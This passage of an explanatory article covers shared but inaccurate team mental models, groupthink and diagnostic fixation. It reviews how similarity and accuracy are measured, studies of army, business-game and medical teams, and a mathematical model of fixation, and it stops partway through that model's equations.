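# Shared but inaccurate mental models, groupthink and collective fixation in crises

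## What a shared mental model is, and why sharing is not accuracy

A shared mental model is an understanding of a task, a situation or a team that the team's members have in common. Psychologists introduced the idea to teamwork research around 1990 to explain how expert crews coordinate almost without speaking. Researchers have since applied it to soldiers, surgical staff, software developers and nuclear plant operators.

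A team's shared understanding can also be wrong. Members who all misread an emergency in the same way may work together smoothly on the wrong problem, and they may take longer to discover the mistake because nobody disagrees. Fixation and groupthink are related, better-known ideas. Fixation means persisting with a diagnosis or plan despite available evidence against it. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions caused by members' striving for agreement.

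### Mental models, in one head and in several

The term "mental model" was first applied to individuals. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and psychologists used it and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They defined a mental model by its function, as whatever allows a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. For example, a driver uses a mental model when she hears a grinding noise, suspects the brakes and expects the noise to stop once she lifts her foot off the brake.

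Rouse and Morris warned that their own term, used loosely, would produce only the finding that people have to know something to do their jobs. They also thought that nobody would ever see completely into another person's model. They cited four studies in which investigators inferred people's models of a system from their control actions or predictions. In all four, the inferred model differed systematically from the real system. Some inaccuracy is therefore normal, and the errors matter when they affect the task at hand.

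Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse applied the concept to teams in 1990 and developed it in a 1993 chapter. They proposed that members of an effective team share four models: their equipment, their task, how they interact, and one another's skills and weaknesses. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2000) combined the four into two, and most later work does the same. Taskwork models cover equipment, procedures and conditions. Teamwork models cover roles, communication habits and what members know about each other. In an emergency, one kind of model can be accurate while the other is wrong. For example, a fire crew may know exactly who does what but be mistaken about what is burning. Another crew may correctly identify what is burning, but fail to shut off the gas because each member assumes someone else has done it.

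In *Measuring Team Knowledge*, Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) added a distinction between the lasting knowledge that team members bring from training and experience and the temporary picture of a situation that they build while working in it. Doctors with an excellent general understanding of heart attacks and lung clots can still agree on the wrong diagnosis for a particular patient.

"Shared" is also ambiguous, because it can mean held in common, like a belief, or divided, like a dessert. Cooke and colleagues pointed out that a nurse does not need to know everything a surgeon knows. The nurse needs some knowledge in common with the surgeon and some that is only compatible with the surgeon's.

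*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes the standard definition from Cannon-Bowers and Salas, which describes knowledge structures that enable team members "to form accurate explanations and expectations for the task". Taken literally, this definition makes a shared but inaccurate mental model a contradiction in terms. It is better to leave accuracy out of the definition and treat it as a separate property, as researchers do when they measure these models.

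### Why sharing should help when there is no time to talk

Teams need a shared mental model when members don't have time to ask each other what they think and intend, and must rely on what they already know. According to Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1996), in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, members who share a model notice the same cues and give them the same meaning. They therefore expect the same demands, predict correctly what their teammates will do, and each choose an action that fits with the others' actions. Researchers call this implicit coordination.

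They illustrate this with the blind pass in basketball. A guard throws the ball to a spot without looking, and a teammate is there to catch it because both have read the same pattern of play. They also describe a two-person military jet flying fast and very low. The pilot's display shows much less detail and a much shorter stretch of terrain than the navigation officer's. The officer has to know what the pilot needs and when, in order to call out each turn before the pilot asks. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works. According to Stout and colleagues, teams build this understanding in briefings and practice, and use it when there is no time to talk.

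None of these steps requires the shared reading to be right. If the guard and receiver misjudge the defence in the same way, the pass still goes where the receiver is waiting, and an opponent intercepts it. Talking less also makes teammates less likely to discover a difference of opinion.

### How researchers measure similarity and accuracy

Similarity is how closely team members' mental models match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match a standard, which in most studies is the model held by experts. Researchers usually start measuring both with a questionnaire. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) gave one to 71 combat teams of the Singapore Army ten weeks after the teams had formed. Each soldier received 14 statements about equipment, procedures and tasks, such as whether members train to do each other's jobs, and rated how related the two statements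 in each of the 91 possible pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The soldiers also rated the 91 pairs from a second set of 14 statements, on trust, communication and leadership.

A program called Pathfinder then turns each person's ratings into a sparse network of the connections that matter most to that person. It treats the ratings as distances, with closely related concepts closer together, and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect route is shorter. In Lim and Klein's illustration, the distance is 1 from A to B, 3 from B to C, and 5 from A to C. The route from A to C through B is only 4, so the program drops the direct link.

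To compare two networks, the researcher counts the links they have in common (X) and the total number of links in both (T), and calculates

similarity = X / (T − X).

The denominator is the number of distinct links in at least one of the two networks. The score runs from 0, when the networks share no links, to 1, when they are identical. A team's similarity is the average score over all pairs of members. Its accuracy is the average score from comparing each member's network with the expert's.

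In an invented case, the machines in a data centre are slowing down, and an engineer and an operator have to decide why. Both think that a cyberattack has disabled the cooling. An expert would see a cooling failure with no attack behind it.

| Link between | Engineer | Operator | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and slow machines | yes | yes | |
| Attack and failed cooling | yes | yes | |
| Attack and cutting outside connections | yes | yes | yes |
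| Attack and shutting machines down | yes | | |
| Cutting outside connections and shutting machines down | | yes | |
| Failed cooling and slow machines | | | yes |
| Failed cooling and shutting machines down | | | yes |
| Slow machines and cutting outside connections | | | yes |

The engineer and the operator have four links each and share three, so their similarity is 3/(8 − 3) = 0.60. Each shares one link with the expert, who also has four, so each has an accuracy of 1/(8 − 1), or about 0.14. The Singapore teams averaged 0.20 for similarity on both kinds of model, and 0.20 and 0.18 for accuracy. Networks of five and fourteen concepts are not strictly comparable, but "high" and "low" are clearly relative terms in this research.

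The measure records that two concepts belong together, but not which causes which. The expert's link between slow machines and cut connections would look the same whether the person drawing it thinks that cutting the connections will relieve the machines or that it slowed them down. Causal mapping, an alternative that *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes, records the direction, sign and strength of each influence, but is more tedious to fill in.

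How similar team members' mental models appear also depends on how they are measured, so a claim that a team "shares a model" should include the method. Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, had four-person student teams run a simulated city through an earthquake and measured their models of the same ten decisions by networks, by ranking the decisions, and by rating the importance of each. Similarity by network correlated at 0.42 with similarity by ranking and at 0.23 with similarity by rating, while similarity by ranking and similarity by rating were essentially uncorrelated (0.02).

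### Four kinds of team

A team's mental models can have high or low similarity and high or low accuracy, and each of the four combinations suggests a different kind of behaviour in a crisis.

A crew's mental models can be both similar and accurate. In one example, the crew of a low-flying jet misses a turning point, but the pilot and navigation officer both know roughly where they are, how to get back on course and whether they can still arrive on time. They need only a few words to correct the error quickly.

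A team's mental models can be similar and still inaccurate. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and descended into the Florida Everglades. Nobody measured the crew's mental models, so using the crash as an example is an interpretation, but it fits the pattern one would predict. The crew worked together in an orderly way on the wrong problem, and no disagreement interrupted them. When a team shares an inaccurate model, correction has to come from an instrument, an outsider or the event itself.

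**Dissimilar and accurate.** Imagine a flood control room in which the river engineer knows which embankment is about to fail and the transport officer knows which roads will flood first. Both are right, but they know different things. If they talk, they should reach a good decision, though late. If they cannot, the officer may send buses towards the failing embankment.

Team members' mental models can be both **dissimilar and inaccurate**. For example, as pressure climbs in a chemical tank, one operator might blame the gauge, another a blocked vent and a third an open valve, when the real cause is a runaway reaction. Their disagreement is likely to cause contradictory orders and delay, but every proposal also draws an immediate objection. If an objection leads someone to run a check, the team has a chance to discover its mistake, which the Flight 401 crew lacked.

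The formula makes some of the four easier to fall into than others. High accuracy forces similarity: two members who each score 0.8 against the same expert must score at least 0.6 against each other, because each shares most of the expert's links. (At 0.5 each, they may have nothing in common, since one can hold half of the expert's links and the other the remaining half.) The reverse does not hold, and Lim and Klein quote Mathieu and colleagues' statement that "Similarity does not equal quality". Two members with identical networks score 1 against each other however wrong they are, so a team's agreement sets no minimum for its accuracy.

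Lim and Klein predicted that similarity between team members' mental models would help more as the models became more accurate, since a team that shares a wrong model may have little conflict and pursue the wrong priorities efficiently. That prediction could hold even if agreeing on a wrong model were merely useless, not harmful. The stronger claim, that a team does worse when its members share one wrong model than when they hold different wrong models, needs separate evidence.

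### When there is no expert to compare with

Accuracy measured this way is only similarity to a person the researchers trust. The formula is symmetrical, so if the data centre's designated expert had believed in the cyberattack, a colleague who suspected the cooling would have scored 0.14 and been recorded as inaccurate.

In routine work the trust is reasonable, though even there experts differ. Lim and Klein based their standard on three army captains, each with at least five years of service. The captains' networks matched at 0.71 on average for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork, and the researchers averaged them. Resick and colleagues used three members of their own research team, who knew the game well and settled their differences by discussion. They could do that with some confidence because they had analysed the software that simulated the city and established that a team had to build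 power plants, clear damaged land and build hospitals to avoid a steep loss of population. They also conceded that using a single expert model excludes the possibility that several models are accurate. The same group as in 2000 had tried to avoid this problem in *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (2005), which uses the term "quality" and allows that different models may be equally good.

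Accuracy is even harder to judge in a new kind of crisis than in a problem with several good answers, because there may be nobody whose model is known to be right. The experts learned from earlier crises. If the present one works differently, a high score against their model shows that the team agrees with them even where they are wrong. Cooke and colleagues made accuracy conditional on having a "definitive standard", but in such a crisis there is none until the outcome is known. Researchers also choose the questionnaire's concepts in advance, usually with experts' help. If nobody thought to include "failed cooling", the team and its expert could match perfectly without any of them having considered that cause.

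### Agreeing on an error, fixation and groupthink

Writers on crises often confuse shared but inaccurate mental models with groupthink and collective fixation. Team members share an inaccurate model when, at a given moment, their models are similar and wrong. This can happen even if nobody is pressured to agree or stubborn about changing their mind. Two pilots who trained on the same faulty manual will share its mistake before they meet, and may quickly drop it when an instrument contradicts them.

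Fixation is keeping a diagnosis or plan over time despite available contrary evidence. It can affect one person alone, or a team whose members do not fully agree, if the member with authority persists and the rest carry out orders.

Groupthink explains a bad decision by the members' wish for agreement. Cooke and colleagues suggested that a team whose knowledge overlapped completely would be prone to groupthink, and reported that Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse had a similar worry in 1993. But overlap by itself is weak evidence of groupthink, because every member might have reached the same wrong conclusion alone, in which case the wish to agree did not cause it.

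Members fill in the paired ratings individually, which helps distinguish two kinds of team that would look alike in a meeting. A team whose members sincerely share a mistaken belief would score high on similarity, while a team that agreed in discussion while several members kept their doubts to themselves could score low.

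## What studies find when teams agree on an inaccurate model

On average, teams do better when their members understand the work in the same way. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, a broad term that covers shared mental models and a team's knowledge of who knows what. After correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition correlated with performance at 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Team cognition also helped explain performance beyond how well teams got along and worked together. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. In a companion analysis of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared mental models went with better performance however researchers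 had measured them.

In the larger analysis, similarity correlated with performance at 0.30 and accuracy at 0.34, a difference too small to read much into. The benefit of similarity varied more between settings, though, and in some kinds of work it seems to be almost zero. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that in 80% of settings, the true correlation with performance lies between 0.05 and 0.54 for similarity and between 0.21 and 0.47 for accuracy.

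Seven years later, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 128 studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017). They found similar results, with 0.35 for team cognition overall and 0.39 for mental models that were shared or accurate. Because they pooled the two properties, the update doesn't show which matters more.

These averages don't show what happens to teams that agree on something false. If most of the teams studied are roughly right about their work, agreement will help on average even if it hurts the few that are wrong. To find out, researchers have to measure similarity and accuracy in the same teams and test whether the effect of one depends on the level of the other, which is called an interaction.

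To show that agreeing on an inaccurate model hurts performance, a study has to compare inaccurate teams that agree with inaccurate teams that don't. An interaction between agreement and accuracy isn't enough, because it can appear whether or not agreement does harm. Suppose agreement raises the scores of teams with accurate models from 6 to 9 and leaves teams with inaccurate models at 4. The effect of agreement differs by 3 points between the two groups, but it harms neither. If agreement instead raises the accurate teams from 6 to 7 and lowers the inaccurate ones from 4 to 2, the difference is still 3 points, but the inaccurate teams would have done better to disagree.

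### A business game with 68 teams

The most direct evidence that agreeing on a wrong model can be worse than disagreeing comes from a business game. In *When shared cognition leads to closed minds*, Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen (2016) studied 319 workers and students in 68 teams, each of which ran a simulated company for five weeks. Every week, the teams made decisions about marketing, production, staffing, purchasing and finance. A program compared each team's decisions with those of up to seven rivals and calculated each company's share price. Strikes, wars and natural disasters in the game could upset a team's plans.

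The researchers studied members' understanding of time, meaning deadlines, pace and the order of tasks. In week 3, each member rated how closely four statements were related, two at a time. The statements were about allocating time to each activity, agreeing how long decisions take, planning each member's work, and setting up a weekly plan. The researchers measured similarity by how well members' ratings correlated with one another, and accuracy by how close they came to the average ratings of 12 people who had won the game in earlier years. In week 4, members answered 15 questions about team learning, such as whether they analysed their errors, explored different perspectives and drew conclusions together.

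Neither similarity nor accuracy predicted learning by itself, but their interaction did. If S and A are a team's similarity and accuracy, measured from the average, the published coefficients give

difference in learning score = −0.35 × S + 0.53 × A + 2.15 × S × A.

One more unit of similarity therefore goes with a change in learning of −0.35 + 2.15 × A. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.37, so for a team one standard deviation below average in accuracy, the change is −0.35 − 0.80 = −1.15, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). For a team one standard deviation above average, it is +0.45, which could well be due to chance (p = 0.13).

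The same equation gives the expected learning score for four kinds of team, each one standard deviation above or below average on each of the two properties. The figures show how many points, on a seven-point scale, each team differs from one that is average on both.

| | Less similar models | More similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate models | +0.26 | −0.65 |
| More accurate models | +0.02 | +0.37 |

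Among the less accurate teams, those that agreed reported about 0.9 points less learning than those that disagreed. That is a large gap, since the standard deviation of the learning score was 0.68.

In Santos and colleagues' explanation, members who disagree about how long a decision takes have to discuss it, and may discover that both of them are wrong. When members agree, they hear a colleague repeat their mistake and take it as confirmation. The researchers call this closed-mindedness, which Janis listed among the symptoms of groupthink. But they did not observe anyone dismissing new information, so this is their interpretation, and members who agreed may simply have seen nothing to discuss.

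"Inaccurate" also has a rather mild meaning here. The average team's ratings differed from past winners' by about one point on a seven-point scale, and those of a team one standard deviation less accurate differed by about 1.4 points. All four statements were about organising time, so a team could be completely wrong about its market or its rivals and still count as accurate. The winners may not have been the right standard either. Santos and colleagues concede that some of them might have won despite a weak grasp of timing, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a team's final share price (−0.05).

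The study's evidence is weakest on the link between learning and results. Members' self-reported learning was not reliably associated with a higher share price. (The paper gives the correlation as −0.14 in the text and 0.14 in a table, and neither differs significantly from zero.) The case for harm depends on adaptation, which is how well members thought their team had coped with unexpected events. Teams that reported more learning also reported more adaptation, and teams that reported more adaptation had higher share prices. Through this indirect link, one more point of learning went with a share price about 0.06 euros higher. The 0.9-point gap in learning would then correspond to a difference of about 0.05 euros, compared with an average share price of 2.07 euros.

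But the members rated both learning and adaptation themselves, and people who think well of their team are likely to rate it highly on both. Learning also takes time and attention that a team could spend on the task itself, according to Santos and colleagues, so a team that learns less doesn't necessarily do worse. Their paper reports no test of whether similarity and accuracy interacted in predicting the share price, which would be the most useful result here.

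### A contrary result from the Singapore Army

Lim and Klein tested whether agreement between teammates' mental models and the accuracy of those models interact in predicting performance, and found no interaction. Three weeks after filling in the questionnaires, their 71 combat teams spent a day on a jungle circuit with six tasks, including securing a road junction, laying an ambush and carrying casualties to a helicopter. After each task, an assessor rated from 1 to 7 how efficiently and well the team had worked.

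Similarity and accuracy both correlated with better performance. For taskwork models, the correlations were 0.29 for similarity and 0.42 for accuracy, and for teamwork models they were 0.21 and 0.23. After Lim and Klein allowed for differences between the three battalions, taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained a further 19% of the variation in performance. Some of these results are less secure than they look because Lim and Klein used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the separate contribution of taskwork accuracy would not have been statistically significant.

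Adding the interaction between similarity and accuracy explained no more of the variation in ratings. Teams of soldiers with less accurate models still seem to have done better when their members agreed, and the estimates suggest that agreement helped them nearly as much as it helped the more accurate teams. Among the less accurate teams, those one standard deviation above average on taskwork similarity were rated about 0.6 points higher than those one standard deviation below. The difference was about 0.7 points among the more accurate teams.

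This may be because an instructor told the soldiers to secure the junction, so they didn't have to work out what the problem was. They mostly had to coordinate, and people can coordinate around a mediocre plan as long as they all have the same one. The assessors also rated speed and care, so a team that worked smoothly on something of secondary importance might still have scored well. The 2010 meta-analysis fits this suspicion, since similarity correlated at 0.37 with performance as judged by people but at only 0.25 with objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed.

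### Why similarity and accuracy are hard to separate

Lim and Klein were surprised by their result. They suggested that they might have missed a real interaction, because interactions are hard to detect and they had studied only 71 teams.

Similarity and accuracy also tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.57 for taskwork models and 0.53 for teamwork models. Teams that agreed were usually also closer to the experts, which left few teams that agreed and were wrong. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 would put about 11 of the 71 teams above average on similarity and below average on accuracy, compared with about 18 if the scores were unrelated. The expected number of teams more than a standard deviation above average on similarity and more than a standard deviation below on accuracy would drop from about two to 0.2, so a study like this one may not include any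 clear example of a team that agreed on an inaccurate model.

Highly accurate models are necessarily similar, but these teams' accuracy scores were too low for that to explain the correlation, which probably has other causes. A soldier who answers 91 questions carelessly will match neither his teammates nor the captains, which lowers his team's scores for both similarity and accuracy. Ability may matter too. Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues (2010), in *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, found that teams with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more similar and more accurate. If abler teams also perform better for other reasons, a study can mistake an effect of ability for an effect of similarity.

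Measurement error makes interactions harder still to detect, because researchers test for them by multiplying the two scores, which compounds the errors in each. If two unrelated scores each have a reliability of 0.7, the reliability of their product is only about 0.49. The correlation between accuracy and similarity can also produce interactions that aren't there. Suppose accuracy helps more and more as it increases, and similarity does nothing. Because the most accurate teams also tend to be the most similar, similarity could appear to boost the effect of accuracy.

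Lim and Klein's null result is informative because their army study would probably have detected an effect on performance as large as the one that Santos and colleagues found on learning in the business game, though it could easily have missed a smaller one. Lim and Klein estimated the taskwork interaction at 22.71 with a standard error of 59.04. Both figures are large mostly because the teams' scores varied by only about 0.04. In standard deviations, the estimate is roughly 0.03 with a standard error of 0.09, so the true value probably lies between −0.15 and 0.2. The same conversion puts the interaction in the business game at about 0.47. The calculation assumes that the pattern among ordinary teams continues in a straight line to the rare teams that strongly agree and are badly wrong.

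In the business game, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.15, which made them much easier to separate. But the correlation may be low partly because Santos and colleagues measured the two differently. Similarity depended on whether members' ratings rose and fell together, and accuracy on how far the ratings were from the experts'. If one member rates the six pairs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and another rates them 5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, their ratings correlate perfectly, so they count as sharing a model. But if the experts' ratings match the second member's, the second member is exactly right and the first is four points off on every pair. Some of the teams that count as similar but inaccurate may therefore have contained real disagreement. *Adaptive Team Performance* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers dealt with this problem by also measuring the distance between members' ratings.

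### What other experiments add

Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues had 67 three-person teams perform a simulated search and capture task. Teams with more accurate models were more likely to accomplish their goals, and their members thought they had coordinated better. The similarity of members' models was related to neither outcome, only to team viability, which roughly means the members' capacity and willingness to keep working together. Agreement therefore seems to have made teams more content without making them more successful. If that holds more widely, members of a team that shares a mistake could feel that things are going well.

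The 2005 laboratory study *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* addresses the question more directly. According to Lim and Klein, the quality of the teams' models did not predict performance by itself, but it did interact with similarity for teamwork models. Teams did best when they shared a high-quality model of how to work together. This supports the idea that agreement helps more when the model is good, but it doesn't show that teams sharing a poor model did worse than teams that disagreed.

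Other experiments suggest that mental models matter most when circumstances change. In *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (2000), Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu put 237 students into 79 three-person tank crews and had them fight in a simple simulation. They varied the leaders' briefings, the crews' training in working together, and whether the battlefield was familiar. Briefings and training both affected the crews' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. The models predicted performance more strongly in unfamiliar conditions than in routine ones. Lim and Klein report that accuracy also went with better performance in this study, but they cite another from the same year that found no such relationship. Crises are unfamiliar almost by definition, so a good model should be especially valuable in them, although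 that is also when a team is least likely to have one.

There is evidence that disagreement can also cause problems in medical teams. For *Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance*, Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues (2011) filmed 31 pairs, each a trainee anaesthetist and a nurse, as they put a simulated patient under general anaesthesia. Two psychologists recorded how much the partners monitored each other, and two expert anaesthetists rated their performance against a checklist. In pairs whose mental models differed, more monitoring went with worse performance, although watching closely might be expected to help them catch each other's mistakes. A nurse who expects the wrong next step may misread what she sees, or watching a colleague may take attention away from the patient.

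Burtscher and colleagues also found that similarity and accuracy "interacted to predict team performance". That wording could mean that sharing an inaccurate model harmed performance or only that it didn't help, so it isn't evidence of harm.

The table sets out what each study measured and found.

| Study | Task and sample | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Five-week business game, 68 teams | Ratings of four statements about time; past winners as the standard | With low accuracy, more similarity went with less self-reported learning; with high accuracy, no significant relationship |
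| Lim and Klein | Six military tasks, 71 combat teams | Networks of 14 taskwork and 14 teamwork statements; army captains as the standard | Both properties went with better performance; no interaction |
| Resick and colleagues | Simulated search and capture, 67 three-person teams | Similarity and accuracy of models of the task | Accuracy went with reaching goals; similarity only with team viability |
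| *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* | Laboratory task | Similarity and quality of taskwork and teamwork models, with several experts' models as standards | Best performance with shared, high-quality teamwork models |
| Marks and colleagues | Tank simulation, 79 three-person teams | Members' accounts of the ideal sequence of actions | Accuracy went with better performance; models mattered more in unfamiliar conditions |
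| Burtscher and colleagues | Simulated anaesthesia, 31 pairs | Concept maps; filmed monitoring | Monitoring went with worse performance when models differed; similarity and accuracy interacted |

### How strong the case is

Only the business game supports the claim that sharing a wrong model is worse than disagreeing, and only for self-reported learning, not for results. The army study is the best test of that claim for performance, and its estimates are in the opposite direction. The weaker claim, that agreement is worth less when the model is wrong, has somewhat more support, but the army study found no sign of that effect. It is reasonable to believe that agreeing on a wrong model can stop a team from asking questions, but research has not shown that such teams fail more often than teams that disagree.

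The two main studies may not contradict each other. A team that stops asking questions loses little if it already knows what to do and only has to coordinate, as the soldiers did, but it could lose a great deal if it is treating the wrong disease. None of the six studies was designed to test the second situation. The soldiers received their orders, and the anaesthetists knew what procedure they were doing. The companies did face strikes and disasters, but the questionnaire covered how they organised their time, not what they thought was going wrong.

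The timing of the measurements also matters. If a shared mistake does harm by delaying correction, teams that share one should take extra minutes or days to change their minds after contrary evidence arrives. Santos and colleagues measured mental models once, in week 3, and Lim and Klein measured them once, three weeks before the jungle circuit. Neither study recorded when a team discovered that it was wrong.

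An overall accuracy score can also miss a critical mistake. *Are you with me?* (2026) makes the related criticism that most studies assess mental models after the event and give a single similarity score that doesn't distinguish between kinds of misalignment. The Flight 401 crew may have agreed with the experts about nearly everything in the cockpit except whether the autopilot was holding their altitude. Researchers would have scored such a crew's mental models as similar and accurate. If such cases are common, existing studies could be underestimating the danger of shared but inaccurate models.

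Some researchers don't measure accuracy, sometimes for good reason. In the *Adaptive Team Performance* experiment, the researchers measured only how far members agreed, because there was no one correct way to work. *Do inconsistent mental models impact performance?* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that inconsistent models make teams worse at carrying out their plans, because members who interpret a goal differently will pursue it differently. A comparison between teams that share an inaccurate model and teams that disagree should include the problems disagreement causes, since a team that disagrees about a fire may take longer to start fighting it.

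An experiment could settle the matter more directly by creating the mistakes on purpose. Researchers could give every member of some control-room teams a manual with the same error, and give each member of the other teams a manual with a different error. They would then stage a fault that contradicts all of the manuals, and measure how long each team took to notice and how much damage the fault did before then. Because the researchers would assign teams at random, differences in ability could not explain the result. They could also create as many teams that agreed on an inaccurate model as they needed.

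## How a wrong diagnosis holds on against the evidence

Research on fixation is about how long people take to change their minds after contrary evidence arrives, which the team studies did not measure. Most of this research comes from operating theatres, control rooms and accident inquiries.

### Three forms of fixation

The first diagnosis is often reasonable given the early evidence. A person is fixated when they keep to it even though they saw, or could have seen, a sign that it was wrong. Someone who lacks the knowledge to understand the sign is making a different kind of mistake.

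De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixation in 1990, and anaesthetists still teach them. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) illustrates two of them with cases in which the patient died. In the pattern called "this and only this", people consider only one explanation. In one case, a surgical team had passed a breathing tube through a man's nose and then found it hard to push air into his lungs. They decided that his airways had gone into spasm and never considered that the tube might have kinked, and he died from lack of oxygen. People in this state tend to repeat the same action or recheck the same reading, and may not try anything else even when they notice that nothing is working.

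In the form of fixation called "everything but this", people consider several explanations but never the right one. An eight-year-old boy's heart stopped after an appendix operation because his intravenous feed contained ten times the prescribed amount of potassium. The team tried hard to resuscitate him but did not consider that his potassium might be too high. This pattern can be hard to recognise as fixation because people who jump from one treatment to another don't look stubborn.

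In the "everything is okay" form of fixation, people don't accept that there is a problem. They explain away each alarming reading, for example by blaming the sensor. Such cases are hard to judge fairly afterwards, because sensors do fail and many alarms are false, so sensible staff have to ignore some of them.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

For her dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) watched 39 trainee anaesthetists deal with an emergency in a simulated operating theatre, with a full staff and a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each doctor took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could have explained the drop, but some of the evidence contradicted each of these. The real cause was mucus that partly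 blocked her breathing tube. Enough air got through to sustain her for a while, but only treating the blockage would help her for long.

Rudolph followed what the doctors said and did, reviewed the video with them afterwards, and found four ways of handling the problem. Stalled doctors barely came up with a diagnosis and did very little. Fixated doctors quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and stuck to it. Vagabonding doctors jumped between diagnoses without testing any of them properly. Adaptive doctors considered several diagnoses and worked through enough treatments and tests to rule some diagnoses out. The table gives the average for each group.

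| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Doctors who solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

More doctors failed by vagabonding than by fixating. The vagabonding doctors considered more possibilities than the adaptive ones, as the usual advice for fixation recommends, but none of them solved the problem. The adaptive doctors stood out because they followed a diagnosis through more steps. Some of the differences in the table are unsurprising because Rudolph used this kind of behaviour to identify the four groups. The finding that only adaptive doctors cleared the tube is more informative.

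Vagabonding can resemble the "everything but this" form of fixation in that people keep changing their minds, but a vagabonding doctor may think of the right diagnosis and then drop it before testing it. Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in the doctors' reflection, communication and ability to catch their own errors as they worked. She did not think they lacked technical knowledge.

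### How belief in a diagnosis protects itself

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how doctors with similar training could fail in different ways. In the model, a doctor acts, interprets the results and thinks of alternatives, all at the same time. The journal version is *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009).

Acting produces evidence. Each diagnosis comes with a standard series of treatments and tests, and D is the share of them that the doctor has completed, from 0 to 1. With time in minutes,

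change in D per minute = (1 − D) / 8.

As the doctor completes more steps, the evidence gets clearer. C is how plausible the diagnosis looks from the evidence alone:

C = B + D × (T − B).

B is how strongly the doctor believed the diagnosis when she adopted it, and T is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. C equals B before she has taken any steps and T once she has completed them all.

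Her belief affects how much of this evidence she takes in. P is how plausible she currently finds her leading diagnosis, and W is the weight she gives to the evidence:

W = (1 − P)^E.

The exponent E sets how strongly belief closes her mind. If she is 0.9 sure, an E of 1 reduces the weight to 0.10, while an E of 0.15 leaves it at 0.71. Her new judgement N combines the evidence with her existing confidence, and her belief moves towards it:

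N = C × W + (1 − W)

change in P per minute = (N − P) / 2.

The term (1 − W) makes belief self-confirming, because any weight the doctor withholds from the evidence counts as full support for her diagnosis. If she gives the evidence a weight (W) of 0.7, the remaining 0.3 is treated as full support. As her belief grows, that remainder grows too, which raises her belief further.

Meanwhile, the patient isn't getting better, so another diagnosis starts to look attractive. Its plausibility, Q, starts at zero and grows:

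change in Q per minute = M × (1 − Q) / 4,

where M is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2P. If she is more than 0.5 sure of her leading diagnosis, M falls below 1 and the alternative gains ground more slowly. Once Q overtakes P, the alternative becomes her leading diagnosis. She keeps the level of belief it has reached but begins its treatments and tests from scratch, and a new alternative starts from zero.

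### One patient, three doctors

In the main simulations, Morrison and colleagues made the first three diagnoses wrong, the fourth right and all later ones wrong. Each run lasted 25 minutes and started with P at 0.5. Only E differed between runs. They present the runs as charts. The approximate figures in this table come from solving their equations.

| | E = 1 (fixation) | E = 0.5 (adaptive) | E = 0.15 (vagabonding) |
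|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on evidence at the start | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Highest belief in the first, wrong diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Time at which she drops it | Not within 25 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Time at which she adopts the right diagnosis | Never | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Outcome at 25 minutes | Still on the first diagnosis | 0.96 sure of the right one | Has dropped the right one |

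The adaptive doctor starts with no steps completed, so C is 0.5 and the evidence favours neither side. With a weight of 0.71, her new judgement is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.29, or about 0.65. Her belief therefore begins to rise by about 0.07 a minute, although she has learned nothing. But each step she completes lowers C, because the diagnosis is wrong. Her belief peaks after just under three minutes, and the alternative overtakes it about a minute later. She drops the second and third diagnoses in the same way, after five and six minutes. When she reaches the right one, the evidence and her confidence both raise her belief, and she stays with it.

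For the fixated doctor, W is simply 1 − P, and her new judgement becomes

N = C × (1 − P) + P.

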